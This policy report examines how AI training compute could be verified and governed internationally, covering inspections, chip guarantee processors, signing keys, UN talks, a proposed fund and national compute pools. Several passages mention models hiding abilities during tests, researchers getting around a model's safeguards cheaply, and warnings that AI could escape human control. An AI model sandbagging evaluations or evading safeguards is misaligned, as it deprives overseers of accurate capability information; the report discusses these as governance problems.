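A pass also doesn't show that the company trained nothing else, since it could have used the same chips for a second, secret model. Power meters would help detect this. If they showed 60 days of heavy use and the declared run accounted for 44, the company would have to explain the other 16. The meters would not reveal a second data centre, so inspectors would still need the other layers.

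### What the inspectors learn

The inspectors would know how many chips the company had, how it had connected them, when it was training and whether it had passed. They would not see the weights, training data or code, and they would not need to learn the exact number of operations, only that it was below the limit.

A pass or fail result carries one bit of information. The weights of the Brazilian model, stored as 16-bit numbers, contain 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal them through a few hundred test results. But even one result can be sensitive. A foreign government might learn a great deal from whether an army's model could break into a particular kind of computer. The country under inspection therefore needs to limit the number of tests and review the program that runs them, even if the questions stay secret.

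Some disputes may need human judgment. Harack and colleagues consider letting a human assessor examine the data inside the neutral site and send out only a yes or a no. Because the assessor's memory can't be erased, the most extreme version would require the assessor to live in an isolated place for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

To keep an enemy from targeting military chips, the Oxford report suggests putting them in a shipping container, letting inspectors examine and seal it, and then allowing the army to move it to a secret location. Sensors would keep reporting that the seal was intact. The sensors could still reveal the location, because an enemy could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and see when each container's sensors registered it. The remedies include shielding the container and keeping the raw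 sensor data from the inspectors.

The neutral data centre is the least certain part of the plan. Both sides have to trust it with their most valuable secrets, but when Harack and colleagues wrote, the main security problems had no publicly known solution that would withstand a capable state. Nvidia's H100 chip already supports confidential computing, which lets it process data that the machine's operator can't read, but Nvidia did not design this feature to resist sophisticated physical attacks, so the neutral site would need guards and cameras as well as encryption.

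The country that hosted the site would gain little power over the others, especially if several countries had such sites and nobody depended on just one. A state without a chip industry could therefore be a useful host if it had reliable electricity, good security and the trust of both sides.

As an optional feature, the company's system could lock the finished model with two keys, one held by the company and one by the inspectors, who would release theirs after the check. This would stop the company from using a forbidden model while it waits for the verdict. But it would also make the inspectors much more powerful, because they could withhold their key and so approve or block products as well as check facts. A start-up could go bankrupt during a long dispute with them. A treaty that used this lock would need a deadline for the inspectors' decision and an independent holder for a spare key.

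### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, which adds a "guarantee processor" to every AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world and monitors the data and instructions that pass between them. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the report. The processor could sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their statements into one, and inspectors would see only that final statement. The same hardware could also check a chip's approximate location.

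A tamper-proof case would enclose both processors. If somebody tried to open it, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign statements. It could also blow tiny fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently.

The device can either just produce evidence, leaving governments to decide what to do about a violation, or enforce rules itself, for instance by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit or preventing a model from leaving approved chips. Governments could change the rules through software updates as they learned more about the risks. A chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

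Sovereignty here depends on who signs the updates. Petrie and colleagues describe arrangements in which the signers range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. For a worldwide agreement, they suggest requiring signatures from either some "key states" or a large majority of all members. Kenya would probably have no say under the first option. Under the second, if, for example, 150 states had joined and an update needed 100 signatures, the United States could not impose a rule by itself, and Kenya's signature would count as much as China's.

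If chips stop working after three months without a new update, a group of 51 states could stop every chip by refusing to sign one. If updates needed unanimous consent, a single state could do it. Letting chips continue under the old rules would prevent this, but it would also let an owner avoid a new rule by disconnecting the chips. A better solution might be to let any ten members renew the existing rules, while still requiring 100 signatures to change them.

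The rules would also bind some members more tightly than others. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave by making chips without the device, but they expect the major powers to stay in. In their simple model, the agreement is stable if cheating gives a state no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning isn't much better than the existing balance of power. That calculation is about countries that can choose whether to stay. Malaysia can't make advanced chips, so it would have to accept the device's restrictions or buy new chips from another supplier.

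No device can tell whether a person who asks a model to find flaws in software wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also train a model to hide its abilities during tests. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They also concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could invite abuse, and say that requiring several major states to approve the rules would reduce the danger. That would protect a small country from one powerful state, but not from several that agreed.

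### Starting in "tier 2" countries

Petrie and colleagues published their design in April 2025, a month before the Trump administration abandoned the national caps on chips. They expected American export rules to create some of the early demand. Once a secure design existed, the US government might require it from approved operators in "tier 2" countries, the capped middle group that included Poland and Malaysia. Governments and companies could also choose it for their own high-security sites. It would spread to the leading developers' data centres only later, when the major powers wanted to check on one another.

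This order makes practical sense because the first devices might rely on simple locks, seals and cameras, and a trial would reveal their faults. In return, buyers in tier 2 countries might get more chips and better access to advanced models. A developer could send a model to a country's own guarded chips, so that local hospitals could use it in private but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards. The report describes such access as "irrevocable", which would make it a valuable form of assured access, but it would be revocable if the chips needed a foreign signature every three months.

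The order is a serious problem for equality. The tier 2 countries would test the unreliable early versions, and a false alarm that erased a data centre's memory in Warsaw would hurt Polish users. American companies, which own most of the world's AI computing power, could continue without the devices. The report also suggests that chips might disable themselves if an "untrusted jurisdiction" tried to seize them, and in Warsaw that jurisdiction would be Poland, a NATO ally enforcing its own law.

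The early stage might also become permanent. Once the United States could monitor chips in Malaysia, it would have less reason to accept the same device in Virginia. A treaty could prevent this with a reciprocity rule that bars any state from requiring guarantee devices abroad until the same share of its own large data centres has them.

The United States formally repealed the caps in November 2026, which closed the original legal route. But it could still require such a device for the licences that Malaysia and Brazil now need, and the same objection about unequal treatment would apply.

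Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, supports this kind of hardware for a different reason. He argues that poorer countries depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that restricting these models would drive people to unsupervised alternatives. He would rather let the models circulate and put safeguards in the chips. But many of the people he wants to help run small models on ordinary servers, which would have no guarantee processor. Researchers he cites removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents, a job far too small for any of the six layers to detect. His approach could still help with large data centres, where the choice may be between chips with safeguards and no chips at all.

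### How ready the tools are

Ansari's ratings of hardware mechanisms, from April 2026, have four levels: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. "Near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but need no new science. The ratings for monitoring show how uneven the field is:

| Mechanism | What it shows | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Deployable now |
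| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are probably training AI | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, near-term if it doesn't |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips, and for what purpose | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Deployable now as a rough check, near-term for identifying AI |
| Counters inside chips | How many operations each chip performs | Needs research and development |

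The mechanisms that are ready mostly depend on an honest operator. That is enough for a government that regulates companies on its own territory and can punish them for lying. An inspector who also distrusts the government needs evidence that neither it nor the company can fake. The tools for this are the ones Ansari found least mature: counters in the chips, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits.

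The H100 chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia intended the counters for finding faults, and an operator might be able to manipulate them. Workload classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise the work.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If companies had started in April 2026, the counters would be common between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, more countries might be able to make advanced chips, and it would be harder to ensure that every factory installed the counters.

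In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because they rely less on new features inside AI chips. They think engineers might design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months of concentrated work. That may be true of the first few devices, but Baker and colleagues warn that precise checks could require a sensor for every chip, and so millions of devices. Replacing insecure chips would be even harder, because four million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

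The designers who express confidence are also a small group whose reports share authors. Onni Aarne helped write both the Oxford report and the one on guarantee processors, and Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford and RAND reports. The reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

Ansari would accept a lower standard of security than Petrie and colleagues. He argues that hardware needs to show when somebody has tampered with it, like an IAEA seal, but doesn't have to withstand every attack. The lower standard is easier to reconcile with sovereignty. A broken seal leads to questions and perhaps a visit, whereas if a device destroys the chip, the owner loses it before anyone has asked what happened.

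*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examined how small a data centre could get before each tool stopped working, rather than how ready each tool was. It compared eight proposals, including the Oxford and RAND reports and MIRI's draft, and divided the work into keeping control of monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. As data centres get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to fail.

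Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres housing only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites, and a more thorough search would find more. But if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous, the search would have to include places like universities.

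Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitored sites, partly because inspectors could cut the electricity if everything else failed. They deliberately leave objections about sovereignty out of their analysis, although few things would provoke more such objections than letting foreign inspectors shut down a site. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches. The Oxford and RAND reports do not, but both discuss chips that need a licence to run, which could have much the same effect.

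### Whether a state without chip engineers could check

No state can fully check a finished AI chip, however many engineers it has. Harack and colleagues explain that every known way to map an advanced chip's layers of transistors destroys the chip. Even if the destroyed chip was clean, nobody could prove that the next one was identical. If all they had was the chip, Kenya and the United States would be equally unable to check it, but Nvidia is subject to American law, so the United States has a way to get the design.

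A similar problem arose when the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to help secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistan feared that the technology might also let Washington stop it from using them. According to the Oxford report, no method available at the time could settle the question. Pakistan had plenty of nuclear engineers, but their expertise alone was not enough to settle it.

**Jointly made devices** offer a better chance. Rival states could design a simple monitoring device together, publish the plans and make it in an older kind of factory, where the features on each chip are large enough to examine. It would sit outside the AI chip, so it wouldn't need to be very fast. A country that received 1,000 devices could choose 30 at random and have a laboratory take them apart. If 100 contained a hidden function, the sample would almost certainly include one. If only one did,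 the chance of picking it would be 3 per cent, and that one device might be enough to leak a secret.

Kenya would need a laboratory for this, but not chip designers. It could hire one laboratory abroad, or preferably two in rival countries so that it could compare their results. It could also put the device behind a gateway that limits what the device can send, as with location pings, and ordinary network engineers could check the gateway.

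**A regional checking authority** could spread the cost. Gomes has suggested such bodies, and the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina shows that neighbours can run one. A group of African states could share a laboratory and a permanent technical staff that few of them could afford alone. Each government would still have to trust the staff, but some would be its own citizens, unlike the staff of Nvidia or the US Commerce Department. The authority could take devices apart and help run a neutral data centre, but it still couldn't see inside an H100 chip.

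A regional inspection body would have very little to inspect if it worked only in its own region. Its members would be mainly concerned about American and Chinese data centres, so it would need the right to send people there. A treaty could include its staff in every inspection team, much as Brazil and Argentina inspect alongside the IAEA. The superpowers might resist, but the designs described here would make it easier for them to agree, because the inspectors would see racks and seals but no secret information.

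**Several signing keys** can be required for each update to a device, and anyone with an ordinary computer can confirm that an update carries the required signatures. A buyer can also try an unsigned update and see whether the device rejects it. But neither test would reveal an extra key that the manufacturer had hidden in the hardware, so shared keys protect a country only if somebody can take the device apart.

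The number of signatures needed to renew a chip's operating licence also matters. If five governments each hold a key and all five must sign, each has a veto, and a fire or an attack at one site could stop every renewal. If any three can sign, the system can survive the loss of two keys, but three governments can overrule the other two.

A country that holds a key must also understand what it is signing. An update might contain thousands of lines of code, and a government without specialists would have to sign or refuse without being able to evaluate it. Publishing the code would help, particularly if members paid anyone who found a fault. A regional authority could also review each update for its members before they signed, which would require software engineers but not the ability to make chips.

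## The United Nations talks and the funding of computing capacity

A treaty that shared inspectors and signing keys among many governments would need a forum where all of them could negotiate. The closest existing one is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations set up in 2025 and in which Kenya and the United States have equal seats. Delegates at its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, discussed at length who has AI and who lacks it, but the forum's mandate does not mention inspecting chips.

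### The panel and the Dialogue

The Dialogue and the scientific panel that informs it come from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, which it passed by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. IT-Online reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. No country may have more than two members, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats in total, although they have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and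 colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations in their first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners, but cannot make binding rules. The United Nations lists seven subjects for it. One is the gap in capacity between countries, including the need to build up high-performance computing in developing countries. The others are safe AI, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, open-source software, and the wider effects of AI on society.

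The resolution limits both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. This probably made consensus easier, but it makes computing power awkward to discuss, because hospitals and armies can use the same chips. UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in his opening speech that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield. If the Dialogue tried to negotiate a register of chips, a government could keep a data centre off it by calling the site military.

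The Dialogue may also be short-lived. The panel has a three-year mandate, but Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair that meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

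The organisers had spent six months collecting written submissions and received more than 1,500. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking gives some indication of how most of them see the AI divide, but it counted each government equally, regardless of how many chips it had.

The official result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records where they saw "emerging convergence", which is weaker than a declaration that governments negotiate line by line. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas:

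- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries build "capacity, not access alone".
- Persistent divides, including in computing power, still affect "which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI", so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular need protection.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

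None of the four mentions sovereignty, but the first two come close. A country with access can use someone else's model, but it needs capacity to adapt that model, replace it or choose to do without it. The summary does not specify how much computing power a country needs or require anyone to supply it.

The meeting also produced a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways to report incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the proposal because these are technical steps that countries can take even while the great powers quarrel. The steps would save a Kenyan company from proving the same thing to six regulators, but would not supply it with any chips.

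The session on AI divides came closest to the question of dependence. In an automatic United Nations transcript, an official from the UN's disaster-risk office argues that countries should not become dependent on technologies "that cannot be interrogated, adapted, or governed". Later in the same session El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, described his government's achievements. It had given out 1.2 million laptops and tablets for use with Google Classroom, and Elon Musk's company xAI was providing an AI tutor for every pupil in the state schools, free of charge. (In mountain villages without a connection, he admitted, some pupils had used the laptops to play solitaire.)

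El Salvador has a national AI agency and four AI laws, so it has legal authority. But xAI could withdraw the free tutor or start charging for it, and the government could do little except look for another supplier. The government evidently thinks the risk is worth taking, and pupils who now have a tutor may well agree. In June 2026, a few weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, El Salvador also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and minerals.

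### What $3 billion would buy

The UN has also proposed a fund, which could help with the lack of money and electricity that holds back companies like Qhala in Kenya. A group of advisers to Guterres recommended it in 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide", and he set out ways to pay for it in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). That report sorts countries into five tiers:

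| Tier | Name | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Very little, with unstable electricity and connections |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic machines in universities or government institutions |
| 2 | AI ready | Medium-sized national data centres or clusters |
| 3 | AI-enabled | National platforms and access to advanced cloud services |
| 4 | AI developers | Enough at home to develop their own foundation models |

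The fund is mainly meant to move countries from tier 0 to tier 1, which should take two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The Secretary-General's 2025 report set an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary funding. In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for the full $3 billion to pay for "skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems". He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true if the company's revenue exceeds $300 billion.

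$3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each. That is twice what the abandoned American plan would have let a single country import under ordinary licences, and about 2 per cent of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. The Oxford census found AI chips for rent in 33 countries, which leaves about 160 UN members with none for rent. If the H100s were divided equally among those members, each would get 625, fewer than the roughly 760 that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

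The fund could not sensibly spend everything on chips, because it would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff. If a quarter of the money went on chips, each country would get about 156 chips. With these, a country could train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens in nine days, or adapt an existing model to Swahili in a couple of hours. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about five years. Newer chips offer more computing power for the money, so these figures understate what the fund could buy. The fund could therefore pay for a respectable national research cluster in every country that lacks one, but it could not bring any of them near the leading developers.

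Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of that will go to warehouses, but at this rate the company spends $3 billion in five days. The fund's target is a one-time sum, whereas Amazon and its competitors spend on this scale every year. A cluster that the fund bought in 2027 would be well out of date by 2032, and somebody would have to pay to replace it.

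The fund has a target but no money so far, and no government or company appears to have pledged any. Guterres said in July 2026 that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will probably have to raise the money. A related plan for a network of training and research centres has got further, and more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated a centre.

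The fund would do more to narrow the compute divide than to strengthen compute sovereignty. The 2025 report calls for every country to have a minimum of its own infrastructure, partly to strengthen "national autonomy". For the two lowest tiers, it suggests very small local capacity supplemented by cloud services, because that costs less at the start. In most poor countries the cloud company would be foreign, and the chips would be American in any case. Much of the $3 billion would go to the companies that already dominate the market, as Guterres more or less concedes when he tells them they would benefit too.

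Donors would also gain some influence. The report proposes to tie grants to results agreed in advance, and to forgive part of a country's debt if the government spends the money on AI instead. These are ordinary aid conditions, and a government can refuse them without losing the chips it already has. They are much milder than requiring a chip to get a foreign signature every three months. The fund would help autonomy most by providing local machines that a university owns and can run without the supplier, even if cloud credits bought more computing for the same money.

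### Who invokes sovereignty

Developing countries mostly negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77, which now has more than 130 members. In a statement on behalf of its members and China, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for finance, training and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". It also wanted the Dialogue to remain mainly a meeting of governments, so that states' priorities would be central to its results. The group asked for fair access in several ways and did not mention inspections or limits on AI. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, called for finance and measurable progress on promises that governments had already made.

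The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) adds that she objected to receiving standards that her country had not properly helped to write. Interest in AI has grown at the UN, where 128 delegations raised it that month, up from five in 2022.

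China uses very similar language. At the launch of the Dialogue, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu put sovereign equality first among five principles and said that all countries "have the right to AI development" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma, 2025). He also urged them to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls. A right to AI development is a good argument for China, which cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, though it is also the second-largest holder of AI computing power. Ma promised training and practical cooperation, but he did not offer chips or say whether foreign inspectors could visit a Chinese data centre.

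China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by July 2026. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that few of the signatories were African and none were Western, and they saw few firm commitments. Some thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download.

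In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He thought a good future with AI depended partly on the independence and sovereignty of nations. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. Later that month Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that real AI sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, and that American companies would be glad to sell it.

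That summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, where the talks focused on the dangers of advanced AI. India moved the emphasis to development and access. UN Geneva (2026) reported that Guterres told the meeting that neither a "handful of countries" nor "the whims of a few billionaires" could decide the future of AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. They could agree because it bound them to very little, since its charter on spreading the basic resources of AI more widely is voluntary.

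These governments all appeal to sovereignty, but for different purposes. The Democratic Republic of Congo wants a say in rules that already affect it. The United States wants no foreign body to have a say over American companies, while its own Commerce Department decides whether a data centre in Johor may rent chips to a Chinese customer. China objects to that kind of reach but restricts exports of minerals that foreign chipmakers need. If sovereign equality is the principle, it counts against both China and the United States, and the United States is in a poor position to demand outside supervision of Malaysia's computing power while refusing all such supervision of its own.

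### Where verification is discussed

Even if governments carried out everything in the Geneva summary, the security gap would not narrow, because no country would have accepted a limit on dangerous uses of AI or a way for others to verify compliance. This is partly deliberate, since most of the governments had come to ask for computing capacity, and the talks excluded military uses, which removed the hardest cases.

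The Security Council is free to discuss military AI. On 23 September 2026, executives from three leading AI companies briefed it. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. The companies' leaders asked for controls on the technology they were building, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license the most advanced systems. Around the same time, President Trump dismissed worries about AI risk as a "hoax".

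The Council can make binding decisions, but it has only fifteen members, and the United States and China can each veto anything it proposes. A compute-poor state therefore usually has no vote in the body that could set security rules, though it has an equal seat in UN talks that lack that power. Most of the detailed work on verification happens outside the UN, in the US Congress and in the research groups whose designs are described above.

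The main exception is a short 2025 brief from scientists who advise Guterres, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It recommends computing power as one of the most promising things to check, for the reasons that Sastry and colleagues gave, and describes a system that could start with the largest training runs:

1. A developer notifies its own government or an international body before it trains a very capable model.
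2. The company that supplies the computing power confirms that the notice exists.
3. Only then does the supplier let the training begin.

Governments could turn this into a licence by giving access only to certified developers "from participating jurisdictions". The brief describes that as technically feasible but doesn't address the politics, which are the difficult part for a state without chips. A Kenyan developer who rents computing power abroad could lose access to it because Kenya had not joined or an official in another country had refused to certify them. The system would be fairer if it applied only to runs far beyond what such a developer could afford, as the brief proposes for the early stage.

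The scientists acknowledge weaknesses in the system. Developers might rent computing capacity in a country outside it. Experts also disagree about whether devices that would let rival states check each other's chips can be produced at scale. The most optimistic expect this to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Some governments may also see verification as "an overly intrusive form of governance of their domestic matters", especially if the location or size of a data centre reveals a military secret. The brief's proposed solutions include neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

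This brief provides little independent support for the designs in the previous section, because the experts at its round table included Harack, Baker and Scher, who led the writing of the Oxford, RAND and MIRI proposals. It matters because it brought their ideas to the UN, where states without such experts could read them. The optimists' estimate is also small compared with the proposed $3 billion fund. If UN members spent even 2 per cent of the fund on verification research, they would have $60 million and could insist that the designs be published.

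### Everyone first, or the largest owners first

Governments could begin with an agreement among all states or with one among the few that have most of the chips. The argument for starting with the small group is that the other states can't bind it. Chatham House says the UN process cannot impose constraints on the United States or China. Several of the experts who met at Brookings in July expected nothing substantial from the General Assembly unless those two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when a freely downloadable model causes an emergency. One thought the UN would do best by coordinating bodies that already exist. MIRI's draft treaty follows the same logic by starting with an American and Chinese council.

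One reason to include every country is to prevent evasion. If only two countries accept a rule, a developer can rent computing power in a third. The United States has faced this problem in Southeast Asia, where officials would probably cooperate more willingly with rules that their own governments helped write. Countries without chips also have leverage as customers, because they can withhold their business. A Geneva side event organised by Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) discussed how "demand-side" countries might use that leverage to win an agreement on extreme risks.

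The other argument for inclusion is that it allows a trade. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes to link the testing of the most advanced models to fair access, much as the nuclear treaty exchanged inspections for technology. A government that received computing time under such an agreement would have a reason to keep to it. At present, however, the Dialogue discusses benefits but not verification, and those designing verification cannot promise anyone chips.

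Which side is right depends on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs needs the United States and China before anyone else, and there may not be time to wait for 193 governments to agree. A rule about how chips are tracked or rented out needs the countries that host data centres from the start, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Rules on sharing computing power need whoever will pay for it. Chatham House's suggestion of smaller coalitions inside the UN process suits the last two kinds of rule better than the first.

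If the superpowers begin the negotiations, other countries risk joining after the important terms are fixed. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts of the nuclear treaty, and other countries on the negotiating committee then pressed for and got promises about peaceful technology and disarmament, but without deadlines. Compute-poor states could avoid repeating this by settling their own terms before any agreement between the United States and China. They might ask for what MIRI's draft leaves out, such as a vote on amendments, which is easier to write into a first draft than to add later. The May 2027 meeting in New York is the obvious place to begin, and it will be the last meeting unless the General Assembly extends the mandate.

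## Countries that build or pool their own computing power

Governments can build their own computing power without waiting for a treaty or a UN fund. Many already had plans to do so in June 2026, when the United States ordered the American company Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its most capable AI models. The order covered users in allied countries as well as hostile ones, and some European politicians called it a "kill switch".

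### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos went only to a few trusted partners, who were to use it to defend software against attack. Three days later, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

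The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government's letter gave no details against which to check its account. Anthropic trained a new filter and promised the US government early access to future models. Some American organisations could use Mythos again from 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had used the time to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

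Other governments were alarmed mostly by how suddenly access could end. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against "over-reliance on certain models" without blaming anyone. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). At the G7 summit in France that week, President Emmanuel Macron said his country would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, so an alliance evidently doesn't guarantee access.

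More chips would not have kept Fable running in Europe, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights and a data centre can't run the model without them. To be safe from such an order, a country needs both hardware and a model that it can store and run, which it could train itself or download as an open-weight model. In India, some of the proposals that followed the order were to use open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Nobody can withdraw a model that is already on an Indian server, although its developer can stop releasing better ones.

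### India's subsidised pool

The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, has a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion). Private companies provide the chips, and the government subsidises what Indian start-ups and researchers pay to rent them. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) puts the pool at more than 38,000 chips and the price at about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. A commercial customer would normally pay several times as much.

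*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says the Indian government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing by August 2026. Together they could use 9.3 million chip-hours, which the pool's 38,000 chips could supply in about ten days. This doesn't prove that the pool is idle, because the 20 Indian foundation models that the programme supports may have separate and larger allocations. But Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the companies providing the chips would probably sell time to foreign firms too, which suggests that subsidised Indian demand isn't using all of their capacity.

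The pool is well protected against the failure of any one operator, because 14 companies won bids to take part and customers of one could move to another. It also has chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, which helps if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short. But all five chipmakers are American, so a single order from Washington could stop new supplies from all of them. Amazon and Google rent out their chips mainly through their own clouds, so that part of the pool could stop much sooner than the rest.

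Models last longer than the chips they are trained on. An Indian company that trains a model on the subsidised chips and keeps the weights in India can go on using it after the chips wear out, if it can find other hardware to run it on.

### Europe's shared machines

The European Union has pooled public supercomputers since 2018 through an organisation called EuroHPC, which also includes non-EU countries such as Norway and Turkey. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER, opened at Jülich in western Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers apply for time and generally pay nothing. EuroHPC has also selected 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups technical help and access to its machines.

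JUPITER's operation depends less on foreign companies than the Indian pool's does. EuroHPC owns it, a German public research centre operates it, and Eviden, a French company, built it, so no American cloud company could switch it off. Its AI chips are still American, though. The main European alternative, Rhea, was designed in France and is meant for part of JUPITER, but it is a general-purpose processor that doesn't replace the AI chips, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan.

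In 2025 the European Commission proposed a much larger next step, with up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced AI chips each and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Europe has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, according to figures from the German research institute ifo quoted by DW. That is equivalent to at most a million H100s at the end of 2025. If each new chip were worth two H100s, five gigafactories would match that stock, but they would not double Europe's share because the rest of the world is also building.

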